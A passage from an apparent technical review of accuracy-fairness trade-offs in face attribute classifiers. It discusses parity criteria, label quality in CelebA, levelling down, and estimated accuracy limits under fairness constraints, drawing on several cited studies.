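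Majee and Iyer also report parity gaps for a version built on a vision transformer, and these gaps illustrate the lemma. On "attractive", the true positive rates of the two sexes differ by only 0.8 points, but the parity gap is 25.8 points. The network's balanced accuracy is 80.2%, which implies a $t - f$ of about 60 points. Multiplying this by the base-rate gap of 40 points gives a predicted parity gap of 24 points. For smiling, the same calculation predicts 12.5 points, and the reported gap is 11.9.

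On UTKFace, Majee and Iyer predicted sex and compared ethnic groups. In the training images, one group had two to four times as many men as women and the other had the reverse, while the test images were completely balanced. A balanced test set is reasonable for testing equalized odds, because true and false positive rates do not depend on how many men and women each group contains. But it cannot show how much accuracy would be lost by requiring parity, because balancing removes the difference in base rates. They describe such balancing only for UTKFace, so it does not explain the CelebA results.

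### Equal precision

Predictive parity is a third criterion that a perfect classifier satisfies. It requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in every group:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{Y} = 1, S = w) = P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{Y} = 1, S = m)$$

In the made-up smile results from the first section, 54 of the 60 positive predictions for women are correct (90%), as are 34 of the 37 for men (92%). These rates differ by only 2 points, even though the parity gap is 23 points.

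Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, set separate thresholds for men and women on 26 CelebA attributes to equalize precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Averaged over ten runs, accuracy fell by more than half a point on only two attributes, "big lips" (71.7% to 70.6%) and "wearing earrings" (90.8% to 88.9%). On "attractive", accuracy fell from 82.6% to 82.5%, while the gap in precision between men and women fell from 16.9 to 7.5 points.

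The method was less reliable at closing the gap, narrowing it on 21 attributes but widening it on five, including "narrow eyes", where it rose from 6.3 to 11.0 points. Zeng and colleagues chose the thresholds on one set of images and measured the gap on another. For uncommon attributes, a group's precision is calculated from few positive predictions, which may be why some thresholds did not carry over to the second set.

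Zeng and colleagues left out a 27th attribute, "young", because it failed a condition of their method, which is that the unconstrained classifier's precision in every group must be at least as high as the highest base rate of any group. Suppose 90% of one group have the trait, while the classifier's positive predictions in another group are right only 70% of the time. Predicting the trait for everyone in the first group gives a precision of 90%. The only way to lower that to 70% is to reject people who very probably have the trait and keep less likely ones. They prove that the most accurate classifier under predictive parity can do this, and they advise developers to use another criterion in such cases.

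A classifier also cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates across groups when base rates differ, unless it is perfect. If a classifier of "attractive" had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% for both sexes, its positive predictions would be correct 89% of the time for women and 61% of the time for men, because the label is much less common among men.

### Why fairness penalties can fail on networks that fit their training data

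A small gap in error rates does not reveal whether the worse-off group gained or the better-off group lost. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, argue that for large image networks the second is to be expected. They split each group's error rate on new photographs into three parts:

- noise $N$, the errors that remain because identical inputs can have different labels;
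- bias $B$, the errors that remain because the model cannot fit the pattern in the data;
- variance $V$, the errors that arise because the model learned from one particular sample of photographs.

The difference between the error rates of women and men is then

$$|(N_w + B_w + V_w) - (N_m + B_m + V_m)|$$

For a simple model of data such as loan records, noise and bias are much larger than variance. Noise and bias both show up as errors on the training data, so a developer can balance the groups' errors on that data and expect them to stay balanced for new people.

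A large network can fit its training photographs almost perfectly, which makes bias close to zero. Noise also drops out of the calculation because a dataset like CelebA has only one label per image and so records no disagreement between annotators. This leaves only $|V_w - V_m|$, the difference in how well the network generalises to new women and new men. The training data contain almost no information about this difference. On the training images, both groups have a true positive rate near 100% and a false positive rate near zero, so a penalty for unequal error rates has nothing to correct.

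Such penalties nevertheless narrow the gaps on test images. Zietlow and colleagues explain this by noting that a classifier that guesses at random, or always gives the same answer, satisfies equalized odds perfectly. Anything that degrades a network, such as training noise or unsuitable synthetic images, can bring it closer to such a classifier.

The argument does not extend to demographic parity, as Zietlow and colleagues acknowledge. If a network fits every training label, its parity gap on the training images equals the difference in base rates between the groups, so a parity penalty still has a gap to reduce when the network makes no mistakes on those images.

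### Seven methods and thirteen attributes

To test the argument, Zietlow and colleagues compared seven existing fairness methods with unconstrained networks on CelebA, using sex as the sensitive attribute. They averaged the results over 13 target attributes whose labels an earlier study had judged similar in quality for both sexes: bags under eyes, bangs, black hair, blond hair, brown hair, chubby, eyeglasses, grey hair, high cheekbones, mouth slightly open, narrow eyes, smiling and wearing a hat.

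Each row below compares a method with its own unconstrained baseline. The "better-off" sex is the one classified more accurately on the given attribute. The last two rows show Zietlow and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Accuracy, better-off sex | Accuracy, worse-off sex | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the training images | −0.3 points | −0.5 points | 15.2 → 7.7 points |
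| Predicting sex and target together | 0.0 | −0.1 | 15.2 → 15.1 |
| Separate outputs for each sex | −0.6 | −0.6 | 15.2 → 9.6 |
| Adversarial training | −0.5 | −1.4 | 15.2 → 18.9 |
| Balancing the data with synthetic faces | −0.4 | −0.3 | 12.5 → 9.1 |
| Equal opportunity penalty | 0.0 | −2.3 | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| FairMixup | −3.4 | −5.1 | 8.0 → 3.6 |
| g-SMOTE | +0.1 | +0.2 | 12.5 → 15.1 |
| g-SMOTE, adaptive | 0.0 | +0.2 | 12.5 → 14.3 |

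All seven existing methods made the network less accurate for the worse-off sex. Five also clearly lowered accuracy for the better-off sex, and the other two left it almost unchanged. None traded one sex's accuracy for the other's, which is how people usually picture the trade-off.

In these averages, the worse-off sex lost more accuracy under five of the seven methods, although the paper's abstract describes a larger fall for the better-off group. The abstract's description does fit the true positive rates of the network with the equal opportunity penalty. The higher rate fell from 73.9% to 56.1% and the lower from 61.3% to 52.3%. The gap shrank by about 9 points, but the network missed more people of both sexes who had the attribute.

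Giving each sex its own output instead raised both true positive rates, the higher from 72.3% to 75.6% and the lower from 57.1% to 66.1%, while accuracy fell by 0.6 points for both sexes. A gap in true positive rates can therefore narrow without the classifier finding fewer people who have the attribute.

### More varied faces for the worst-off group

If the gap comes from poor generalisation, the remedy should be more varied training data for the group on which the network does worst. Zietlow and colleagues' method, g-SMOTE, produces such data with a generative adversarial network, a program that turns lists of numbers into realistic images. Theirs can also find the list of numbers for an existing photograph.

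The method starts from one training face and finds others with similar numbers and the same target label. It picks a few of these at random, blends their numbers in random proportions, and generates a face from the result. The new face gets the label the originals share. In the adaptive version, the developer also checks after every training step which group has the lowest accuracy on held-out images and adds new faces for that group.

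With two groups, men and women, g-SMOTE slightly raised accuracy for the worse-off sex, from 90.1% to 90.4%, but the equal opportunity gap widened. A developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the one method that helped the worse-off sex. The gain is small compared with that from a standard package of image augmentations, such as cropping, rotating or recolouring existing photographs, which raised worst-group accuracy from 89.2% to 90.2%. Adding synthetic faces brought it to 90.3%.

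The adaptive version made a larger difference when Zietlow and colleagues defined four groups by combining sex with the target label. Accuracy among men who have the attribute is simply the men's true positive rate, so the worst-group accuracy is now the lowest of the four rates that equalized odds compares. These are averages over 32 attributes:

| Training images | Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
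|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Unconstrained | 85.7% | 62.2% | 19.4 points |
| 10,000 | g-SMOTE, adaptive | 84.9% | 64.4% | 13.3 points |
| 160,000 | Unconstrained | 87.4% | 61.7% | 22.0 points |
| 160,000 | g-SMOTE | 87.3% | 61.8% | 21.9 points |
| 160,000 | g-SMOTE, adaptive | 85.8% | 68.1% | 12.3 points |

With 160,000 images, the adaptive method raised worst-group accuracy by 6.3 points and nearly halved the gap, but it lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 points.

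Generating faces for all groups alike changed almost nothing, so variety alone did not produce this gain. Training the unconstrained network on sixteen times as many ordinary photographs also did not improve its performance on its worst group. Zietlow and colleagues recommend collecting more data specifically for the group with the highest error, and judging a model by that group's error rather than by the difference between groups.

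### The objection to levelling down, and the case for parity

Levelling down means narrowing a gap between groups by making the better-off group, or everyone, worse off. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object on moral and legal grounds to harming one group without helping another. If a cancer screening program detects fewer cancers in the group it used to serve best, for example, the two detection rates may become equal, but no patient in the other group is better off.

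Mittelstadt and colleagues think researchers adopted this position without arguing for it. A fairness measure that records only the difference between groups makes equality the only value, so worsening results for one group counts as much as improving them for the other. They argue that worsening one group's results to achieve equality shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, can stigmatise the group in whose name the harm is done, and fails to serve equality law's aim of improving the position of disadvantaged people.

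The same objection would apply to an age check that recognises 95% of adults in one group and 85% in another. A developer could equalise the rates by turning away more adults from the first group, but this would not help adults in the second.

Giving up some accuracy may still be justified. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that accuracy is often the wrong measure, since a program that never detects a cancer affecting fewer than 1% of people is more than 99% accurate. When a group is harmed by receiving too few positive decisions, they accept that raising its rate can be worth a loss of accuracy. The case for demographic parity is strongest when a positive prediction is itself a benefit, such as an interview or a recommendation, and the group has been receiving too few of them.

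The most accurate parity rule lowers the threshold for one group and raises it for the other. Even where the argument for parity holds, it supports only the first change, because lowering a threshold gives people more positive predictions while raising one only takes them away. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose setting a minimum rate that every group must reach, which they call "levelling up".

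Levelling up can reduce accuracy much more. In the earlier example with two groups of 100 people, changing 20 borderline predictions in each group lowered accuracy by 4 points.

To reach parity without taking a positive prediction from anyone, the developer would have to change 40 predictions from negative to positive in the group with fewer positive predictions. If the probabilities for those 40 are spread evenly from 0.5 down to 0.1, each change loses 0.4 correct predictions on average. Accuracy then falls by 8 points, twice as much as when predictions change in both groups. The most accurate way to reach parity has a smaller loss partly because it takes positive predictions away from the group with more of them.

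## What accuracy means when the labels are subjective or biased

Accuracy on CelebA means agreement with CelebA's labels. When parity between the sexes lowers a network's accuracy on "attractive" by 12.6 to 15.7 points, the network agrees less often with the people who labelled the photographs. Whether it also makes more mistakes depends on whether those labels are correct.

### Who labelled CelebA, and how well

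Liu and colleagues say only that a professional labelling company did the work. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017), an essay on automated beauty contests, draws on emails with Ziwei Liu and reports that the labellers were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China, who worked over three months. It estimates that each labelled about 70 images an hour, seven days a week. With one labeller per image, six an hour would have been enough, so the estimate makes sense only if about 12 people labelled every image.

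*Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) checked CelebA's labels in three ways. Two annotators independently labelled the same 1,000 images. The researchers found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the dataset and counted how often the two copies had different labels. Finally, for the 12 attributes on which the annotators agreed at least 95% of the time, the researchers compared at least 500 positive and 500 negative CelebA labels with a consensus of two people.

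| Attribute | Images on which two annotators disagreed (of 1,000) | Duplicate pairs with different labels (of 5,068) | Positive labels that were wrong | Negative labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 178 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| Bald | 18 | 25 | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| No beard | 34 | 119 | 1.2% | 39.2% |
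| Smiling | 141 | 196 | not checked | not checked |
| Young | 169 | 190 | not checked | not checked |
| Wavy hair | 299 | 441 | not checked | not checked |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | not checked | not checked |
| High cheekbones | 512 | 343 | not checked | not checked |

Some of these errors are differences in definition. For example, Wu and colleagues judged 55.8% of the positive labels for "wearing necklace" to be wrong, but they looked at cropped faces, and the original labellers may have seen the whole photograph.

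An earlier check in *MAAD-Face* (2020) estimated the overall accuracy of CelebA's labels at 85%. The check used only 50 positive and 50 negative images per attribute, and the paper describes its results as indicators rather than exact values.

Neither check shows whether the labels are biased against one sex, because that would require separate error rates for women and men.

### Visible facts, blurred categories and judgements of taste

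An attribute's base rate may differ between women and men because their faces differ, because the photographs are an unrepresentative sample of women and men, or because the labellers judged the sexes by different standards. The likely cause depends on the kind of attribute.

Whether someone is wearing eyeglasses is visible in a photograph, so the label is not subjective. Based on Wu and colleagues' error rates, labelling mistakes could account for at most about 1.5 points of the gap between the sexes in eyeglasses labels, even if every mistake widened it. The gap is at least 10 points, so most of it comes from which celebrities wore glasses when photographed. A parity requirement for this attribute corrects almost no labelling errors, and the accuracy it loses is a real loss on these photographs.

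A visible fact can still have bad labels. The two annotators almost always agreed on whether a mouth was open, yet about a fifth of CelebA's "closed" labels were wrong. (The paper's abstract swaps the error rates for open and closed mouths.)

"Wavy hair" and "high cheekbones" are matters of degree, so each labeller has to choose a cutoff. The base-rate gap of about 31 points for wavy hair may reflect how celebrities style their hair, but labellers may also notice waves more easily in long hair.

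For high cheekbones, the two annotators agreed no more often than chance, while CelebA's own labels were fairly consistent across duplicates. The original labellers therefore seem to have followed a rule that the annotators did not share. Park and He found a correlation of 0.68 between this label and "smiling", so the rule may have depended more on raised cheeks than on bone structure. A network that predicts the label well has learned the labellers' rule.

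Intuition does not reliably predict which attributes annotators will disagree about. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) classifies smiling as objective and "mouth slightly open" as semi-subjective, but Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed about smiling eight times as often as about the latter.

"Attractive" is a judgement of taste, and two annotators agreed on only 62% of the images. Unconstrained networks match CelebA's labels about 80% of the time, so they match the labellers' taste more closely than the two annotators matched each other's. Only 9.5% of duplicate image pairs had different labels, which suggests that the labellers shared a standard or that the same person often labelled both copies.

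Park and He looked for signs of a double standard in the "attractive" labels. They grouped the images by which set of other labels fitted each one best. In the group with youth, make-up and smiling, 75% of women and 28% of men were labelled "attractive". In the group with grey hair, facial hair, double chins and neckties, the figures were 6% and 10%. Looking older or more masculine therefore went with a much larger drop in "attractive" labels for women than for men.

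This pattern fits the idea that labellers held women to a narrower standard. But few women fell into the second bundle, and they may have differed from the men in other ways. Park and He say they cannot separate the labellers' standards from the selection of the images.

### How a fairer classifier can score worse and be right more often

Suppose a test set has 100 women and 100 men, and 50 of each truly have the trait. The labellers record all the women correctly but wrongly give a negative label to five (10%) of the men who have the trait. The recorded base rates are then 50% for women and 45% for men.

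| Classifier | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the recorded labels | 100% | 97.5% | 5 points |
| Predicts the true labels | 97.5% | 100% | 0 points |
| Copies the recorded labels, then switches five random men from negative to positive | 97.5% | 95.5% | 0 points |

The classifier that achieves parity by predicting the true labels is 2.5 points more accurate than the one that copies the labellers' mistakes. It scores 2.5 points lower on the recorded labels only because those labels contain the mistakes.

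The last row illustrates Weerts and colleagues' objection that equalizing the rates does not identify which people are mislabeled. The classifier in that row has the same recorded accuracy and parity gap as the perfect one, but its true accuracy is lower than the original's because most of the men it switched did not have the trait.

If labeling mistakes are random among men with the trait, a classifier can identify which men's predictions to switch from negative to positive. Suppose 10% of men with the trait are labeled negative and all men without it are labeled correctly. A man with true probability $s$ of having the trait, given his photograph, then has a positive label with probability $0.9s$, which is what a network trained on these labels estimates. The correct cut-off of $s = 0.5$ therefore corresponds to an estimate of 0.45. Lowering the men's threshold from 0.5 to 0.45 corrects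 for the mistakes without any parity requirement, but the developer has to know the error rate.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, object that researchers cite biased labels as a reason to build fair models, then score those models against the same labels. *Fairness GAN* (Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) is an example that uses CelebA. It treats "attractive" as a labeller's decision, comparable to a hiring decision, and generates faces and labels meant to satisfy parity. A classifier trained on the generated data had an error rate of 29.1%, compared with 20.2% for ordinary training, but both figures count every departure from the labellers' decisions as a mistake.

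Since true labels are rarely available, Wick and colleagues simulated them. In one experiment, they used COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants in a Florida county, and treated the recorded reoffending as the truth. They then added errors that depended on the defendant's group and trained classifiers on the altered labels. They selected the test records so that both groups had the same true rate of reoffending, an assumption they call "we're all equal". Fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the altered labels but more accurate when measured against the original ones.

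### What if the true base rates differ?

Now suppose that 60 of the 100 women and 40 of the 100 men truly have the trait. The labellers again miss 10% of the men who have it, so they record 36. A classifier that copies the recorded labels is wrong about four of the 200 people, so it is 98% accurate on the true labels. A classifier that satisfies parity must be wrong about at least 20 people, because the true rates differ by 20 points, so it is at most 90% accurate. Parity removes the whole 24-point gap in the recorded labels, although labelling errors account for only four points of it.

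In this simple setting, the labellers' only mistake is to miss positives in the group with the lower base rate, which is no larger than the other group. The best parity classifier then beats one that copies the labels if and only if the true base-rate gap is smaller than the gap the labelling errors added.

Wick and colleagues saw a similar crossover when they left the true base rates in COMPAS unequal. Enforcing fairness lowered accuracy on the true labels until they had added many label errors, after which it raised accuracy.

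The recorded gap between the sexes for "attractive" is 40 points, so labelling errors would have to account for more than 20 points. If the women's labels are right, the labellers would have to have missed more than 40% of the men who deserved the label, and about 59% for the true base rates to be equal.

The recorded labels alone cannot show how much of a gap in base rates is real and how much comes from labelling errors. Recorded base rates of 60% and 36% could mean that 40% of men have the trait and the labellers missed a tenth of them, or that 60% have it and the labellers missed two-fifths. Both possibilities produce the same dataset, so choosing between them requires outside evidence, such as a second set of labels or knowledge of how the labellers worked.

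A skewed sample needs a different remedy from biased labels. In Wick and colleagues' simulations in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), fairness methods that relied on the training data overcorrected when the sample was skewed, but a version that enforced parity on separate, unlabelled data did not. This version assumes that the unlabelled data are fair, which a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper called a critical limitation. *How to be fair?* (2024) revisits the experiments and notes that reweighting the training examples corrects a skewed sample but not biased labels.

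### Correct labels but less informative photographs

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They assume that the labels are correct and that half of each group is positive. The problem is in the inputs, which separate positive from negative cases less clearly in one group. Their main fairness criterion is equal opportunity rather than parity.

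In one example, exam scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In the advantaged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4, so the best pass mark is 2. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4, so the best pass mark is 2.5. At these marks, 2.3% of qualified people in the advantaged group fail, compared with 6.7% in the disadvantaged group.

Lowering the disadvantaged group's pass mark to 2 equalizes these rates. It also passes 15.9% of the group's unqualified people, so accuracy for the group falls from 93.3% to 90.9%. But if the exam had worked as well for this group as for the other, unqualified people would have averaged 0, and a pass mark of 2 would have been the most accurate, at 97.7%.

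Dutta and colleagues prove that such an ideal dataset always exists under their assumptions. But many ideal datasets can fit the same fair classifier, and the proof does not show that any of them describes the real world. A classifier that has to work with the existing exam still makes the extra mistakes.

The practical lesson is to collect better inputs. Dutta and colleagues prove that an extra measurement makes a group's positive and negative cases easier to separate exactly when it contains information about the label that the existing inputs lack. For faces, that could mean sharper photographs of people in the group the network classifies poorly.

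### Scoring models on two sets of labels

The direct test is to train a model on the doubtful labels, then score it against both those labels and better ones. Han and colleagues' benchmark uses only CelebA's original labels, as most face studies do.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) tested ten fairness methods on records of 856 students. Annotators had guessed from each student's record whether the student would pass an exam, and the actual results were also available. The researchers who collected the guesses had primed the annotators in a way that biased them against male students. Defrance and colleagues trained models on these guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses but more accurate when scored against the exam results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the exam results.

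This is good evidence that biased labels can reverse a ranking of fairness methods. We can infer little from it about the size of the effect on faces, because the dataset is small and contains no images, and researchers deliberately induced its bias.

Wu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on faces, although they did not enforce fairness. They corrected CelebA's "mouth slightly open" labels, partly by hand and partly with the help of classifiers, which raised the share of positive labels from 48.3% to 63.4%. They then trained networks on each version. These are the results for a ResNet-50:

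| Labels used for training | Accuracy on original test labels | Accuracy on corrected test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 85.2% |
| Corrected | 85.9% | 95.3% |

Correcting the training data raised accuracy by 10 points when these two networks were scored on the corrected labels, but appeared to lower it by 8 points when they were scored on the original labels. Label errors can therefore produce an apparent loss about as large as some of the measured accuracy losses from achieving parity, even for an attribute that people find easy to judge.

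Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, used the same corrected labels to test a method for biased training data. Their network estimates the probability $h$ that the true label is positive. A fixed formula converts $h$ into the probability that the recorded label is positive, and training compares the result with the recorded label:

$$P(\text{recorded positive}) = h\,(1 - q) + (1 - h)\,r$$

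Here $q$ is the share of true positives that labellers record as negative, and $r$ is the share of true negatives that they record as positive. Both can differ between groups. In the earlier example, $q$ is 0.1 for men and every other error rate is zero, so the formula gives $0.9h$ for men and $h$ for women. After training, the developer drops the formula and uses $h$ as the prediction. The developer can estimate $q$ and $r$ from a small set of examples with both kinds of label.

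In simulations where the groups truly differed, the method, which does not aim for a parity gap of zero, came close to the true gap, while the standard fairness methods wrongly forced the gap to zero. The method was also fairly tolerant of small mistakes in the assumed error rates.

On CelebA, Adriaensen and colleagues trained on the original "mouth slightly open" labels and scored the predictions against the corrected ones. Training on corrected labels had improved the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, by 10.18%. The new method achieved part of that improvement without training on them, and it brought the gaps between groups closer to those in the corrected data.

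The experiment, however, grouped images by whether the face was smiling, whether the photograph was blurry, and whether the face had the "high cheekbones" label, rather than by demographic group. It used these attributes because the labelling errors were correlated with them. Correcting for all three together worked much better than correcting for only one. The study shows that the method can work on photographs, but it does not measure how much of the accuracy lost by enforcing parity between women and men is an artefact.

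### Whose taste would count as correct?

A similar test on "attractive" would need better labels, and it is unclear what would make them better. *Component-Based Fairness in Face Attribute Classification with Bayesian Network-informed Meta Learning* (2025) uses "attractive" as a target but acknowledges that a fairness criterion cannot correct bias in the attribute's labels.

One attempt to avoid personal taste is to define beauty by geometry. *Mitigating Bias in Facial Analysis Systems by Incorporating Label Diversity* (2022) labels a face attractive if its proportions are close enough to the golden ratio, about 1.618. The researchers chose the cutoff that made the positive and negative labels as balanced as possible. These labels are consistent, but they measure facial proportions rather than what people find attractive.

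In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), 550 US adults rated the attractiveness of real and AI-generated faces, with about 20 ratings per image. The average ratings had a correlation of 0.505 with scores from an automated scale based on CelebA, so the scale accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. Part of the mismatch may come from the automated scale or the AI-generated faces rather than from CelebA's labellers. Still, a classifier that closely matches CelebA's labels may match another group's judgments much less well, and the accuracy it loses under parity could be larger or smaller if that group had supplied the labels.

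## Estimates of the best attainable combination of accuracy and fairness

A trade-off curve from one training method shows how much accuracy that method loses as the gap between groups narrows, but another method might lose less. The known-label ceiling may overstate the attainable accuracy, because it assumes a classifier that can always determine the correct label from a photograph. For "attractive" on CelebA, the 2022 group thresholds for men and women could probably reach about 73% accuracy at exact parity, while the ceiling is 83.2%. The best accuracy attainable from photographs at exact parity is somewhere between these two figures.

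### Two limits and three regions

Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, define two trade-off curves for any task.

The label limit, also called the Label-Space Trade-Off, is the highest accuracy a classifier could reach at each level of unfairness if it knew everyone's target label and group. For demographic parity between two groups, this limit is the known-label ceiling, which can be calculated exactly with simple arithmetic.

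The image limit, or Data-Space Trade-Off, is the highest accuracy a classifier can reach from the photographs alone. It can equal the label limit but never exceed it.

The two curves divide a plot of accuracy against unfairness into three regions. For the attribute "attractive", the label limit is 85.3% when the permitted parity gap between the sexes is 5 points. If the image limit were 78%, an accuracy of 75% would be possible and 90% would be impossible for any classifier. Dehdashtian and colleagues call the region between the two limits "possible with extra data".

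"Extra data" could mean more training photographs or more information about each person, such as a sharper picture. Dehdashtian and colleagues describe the limits as properties of the distribution that produced the data. By that definition, more training photographs of the same kind cannot raise the image limit, because they don't make any single photograph more informative. However, a network trained on more photographs can beat an estimate of the limit based on a smaller set.

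### How U-FaTE estimates the limits

Dehdashtian and colleagues estimate both curves with a method called U-FaTE (Utility-Fairness Trade-Off Estimator). For the image limit, it works as follows:

1. A feature extractor turns each photograph into a list of 2,048 numbers. It consists of the first two blocks of a ResNet-18 and one further layer, and starts from random weights.

2. An encoder condenses the list into a single number $z$. It looks for the $z$ that maximizes

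$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Dep}(z, Y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Dep}(z, S)$$

Here $\mathrm{Dep}$ is a measure of statistical dependence similar to HSIC, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of fairness. For equal opportunity, the second term covers only people with a positive label. For equalized odds, it covers people with positive and negative labels separately.

3. While the extractor stays fixed, a standard matrix calculation gives the best encoder exactly. The encoder then stays fixed while gradient descent improves the extractor. Training alternates between the two.

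4. A small classifier learns to predict the target from $z$, and the researchers measure its accuracy and the gap between groups.

5. Repeating this for values of $\lambda$ from 0 to nearly 1 gives the curve. Each setting has five runs with different random starts.

For the label limit, the network also receives the target label and the group as inputs.

Dehdashtian and colleagues fitted the limits without setting aside any images for testing, so that poor generalization would not lower the estimates. (They describe this as using every available image, but their appendix lists 182,637 images for CelebA and 86,744 for FairFace, both fewer than the full datasets contain.) This choice can make the estimated image limit too high, because a large enough network could memorize every label. The estimate would then equal the label limit, no matter how little information the photographs contained.

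Other features of U-FaTE can make the estimate too low. The extractor is small, and only the encoder step has an exact solution. The method also penalizes any dependence between $z$ and the group, whereas parity depends only on which side of the threshold each person falls on. Dehdashtian and colleagues do not guarantee optimality and say that both estimated limits are probably suboptimal.

Because these errors work in opposite directions, the estimated image limit could be above or below the true one.

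### High cheekbones on CelebA

On CelebA, Dehdashtian and colleagues predicted the "high cheekbones" label and compared four groups: young women, young men, older women and older men.

For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the label limit stayed at almost 100% accuracy at every level of fairness, as expected, since a classifier without errors satisfies both. The image limit fell from an estimated accuracy of about 80% when the permitted gap was large to about 60% when it was small.

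An accuracy of 60% is probably too low to be the limit. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate and its true positive rates differ by at most 11 points between groups, roughly the gap that the paper reports for the most accurate pre-trained models on this task. A developer who knew each person's group could randomly change positive predictions to negative until every group had the lowest group's true positive rate. This would add errors for at most 11% of the people with the label, so accuracy would be at least 69% even if everyone in the dataset had the label.

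Equal opportunity and equalized odds do not force a classifier that knows every label to give up accuracy, and Dehdashtian and colleagues therefore conclude that they are more practical than demographic parity. But they also estimate that a classifier working from these photographs would lose about 20 points of accuracy under these criteria.

Of the existing methods compared with the image limit, K-T<sub>Opt</sub> came closest to it under parity and gave the most stable results, but it could not cover the whole range of fairness levels. Adversarial training covered the whole range, but its results varied the most between runs. U-FaTE borrows its dependence measure and its exact solver from K-T<sub>Opt</sub>, so the two curves may be close partly because the methods are similar.

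### Sex on FairFace

On FairFace, the target was sex and the groups were the dataset's seven race categories. Dehdashtian and colleagues found that unfairness could be reduced on this task without losing accuracy, so they report one result for each method and criterion instead of a curve. Each cell gives accuracy, then the remaining gap in percentage points. The equalized odds gap is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

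| Method | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARL (adversarial training) | 92.5%, 6.1 | 93.4%, 1.3 | 91.6%, 3.0 |
| FairHSIC (HSIC penalty) | 91.4%, 5.9 | 91.0%, 1.3 | 93.4%, 2.1 |
| OptNet-ARL (adversarial, with an exact solver) | 93.3%, 5.8 | 92.9%, 1.7 | 93.4%, 2.3 |
| U-FaTE, image limit | 94.4%, 3.1 | 96.2%, 0.3 | 97.9%, 1.1 |
| U-FaTE, label limit | 100%, 3.1 | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0 |

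The trade-off between accuracy and parity is small because the groups' base rates differ by only 3.1 points. A classifier with no errors would have this same parity gap, and with two groups, removing it would lower the classifier's accuracy by at most about 1.6 points.

The paper defines the parity gap for two groups and does not explain how it combines seven groups into one figure. If the 3.1-point gap is an average, one race group could still have a much larger share of men or women than the others.

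The three existing methods left parity gaps of about 6 points, nearly twice the gap in the labels. OptNet-ARL was more accurate than the other two and had a smaller parity gap.

The table also suggests that the image limit for parity is too low. U-FaTE reached 97.9% accuracy when it aimed for equalized odds. If the figures behave as they would for two groups of equal size, each about half women, its parity gap was at most about 4 points, with up to 3.1 from the base rates and 1.1 from the unequal error rates. Reducing the gap to 3.1 points would lower accuracy by at most about half a point, to roughly 97.4%, which is still above the estimated limit of 94.4% at that gap.

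### A thousand pre-trained models

Dehdashtian and colleagues then compared the estimated limits with publicly available models that other researchers had trained for general purposes.

More than 100 were CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text. They can classify a photograph "zero-shot" (without training on the task) by measuring how closely it matches a written description. About 900 others were supervised image models, trained on labelled photographs. For these, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's representation of the faces.

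| Models | Task | How accuracy and unfairness were related |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | High cheekbones, CelebA | No overall relationship reported; accuracy was poor |
| Zero-shot | Sex, FairFace | More accurate models had larger gaps on all three criteria |
| Supervised | High cheekbones, CelebA | The paper's description contradicts itself |
| Supervised | Sex, FairFace | More accurate models had smaller gaps in equal opportunity and equalized odds |

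For the supervised models on CelebA, the paper reports a high positive correlation between accuracy and the two error-rate gaps, which would mean that more accurate models are less fair, but its next sentence concludes that they are fairer. The paper also places the most accurate models in the region of high unfairness, which fits the reported correlation better.

These correlations don't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by making a particular model fairer. The models differ in their training data, and that alone could make some of them both more accurate and fairer. Among the zero-shot models, for example, those trained on CommonPool tended to be fairer on both tasks. Those trained on DataComp were slightly more accurate than the rest on CelebA, and on FairFace they were more accurate but less fair than the CommonPool models.

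Dehdashtian and colleagues suggest that the zero-shot models did badly on high cheekbones because the label is rare in their training data. CelebA's labellers also probably followed their own rule for the label, which may have contributed because a classifier trained on CelebA's labels can learn that rule but a zero-shot model cannot. The supervised models' representations contained enough information to predict the label accurately.

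The most accurate supervised models reached the estimated image limit on CelebA, but only with large fairness gaps of more than 11 points in equal opportunity and equalized odds and more than 20 points in demographic parity. Part of the demographic parity gap must come from the labels, but the other two gaps come entirely from the models' errors.

On FairFace, a few supervised models beat the estimated image limit for equalized odds. A plausible explanation, according to Dehdashtian and colleagues, is that the models had learned from large outside datasets, such as LAION and ImageNet-22K, with many good examples of men and women. But many publicly available models are larger than U-FaTE's small extractor, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of extra data from that of a better network.

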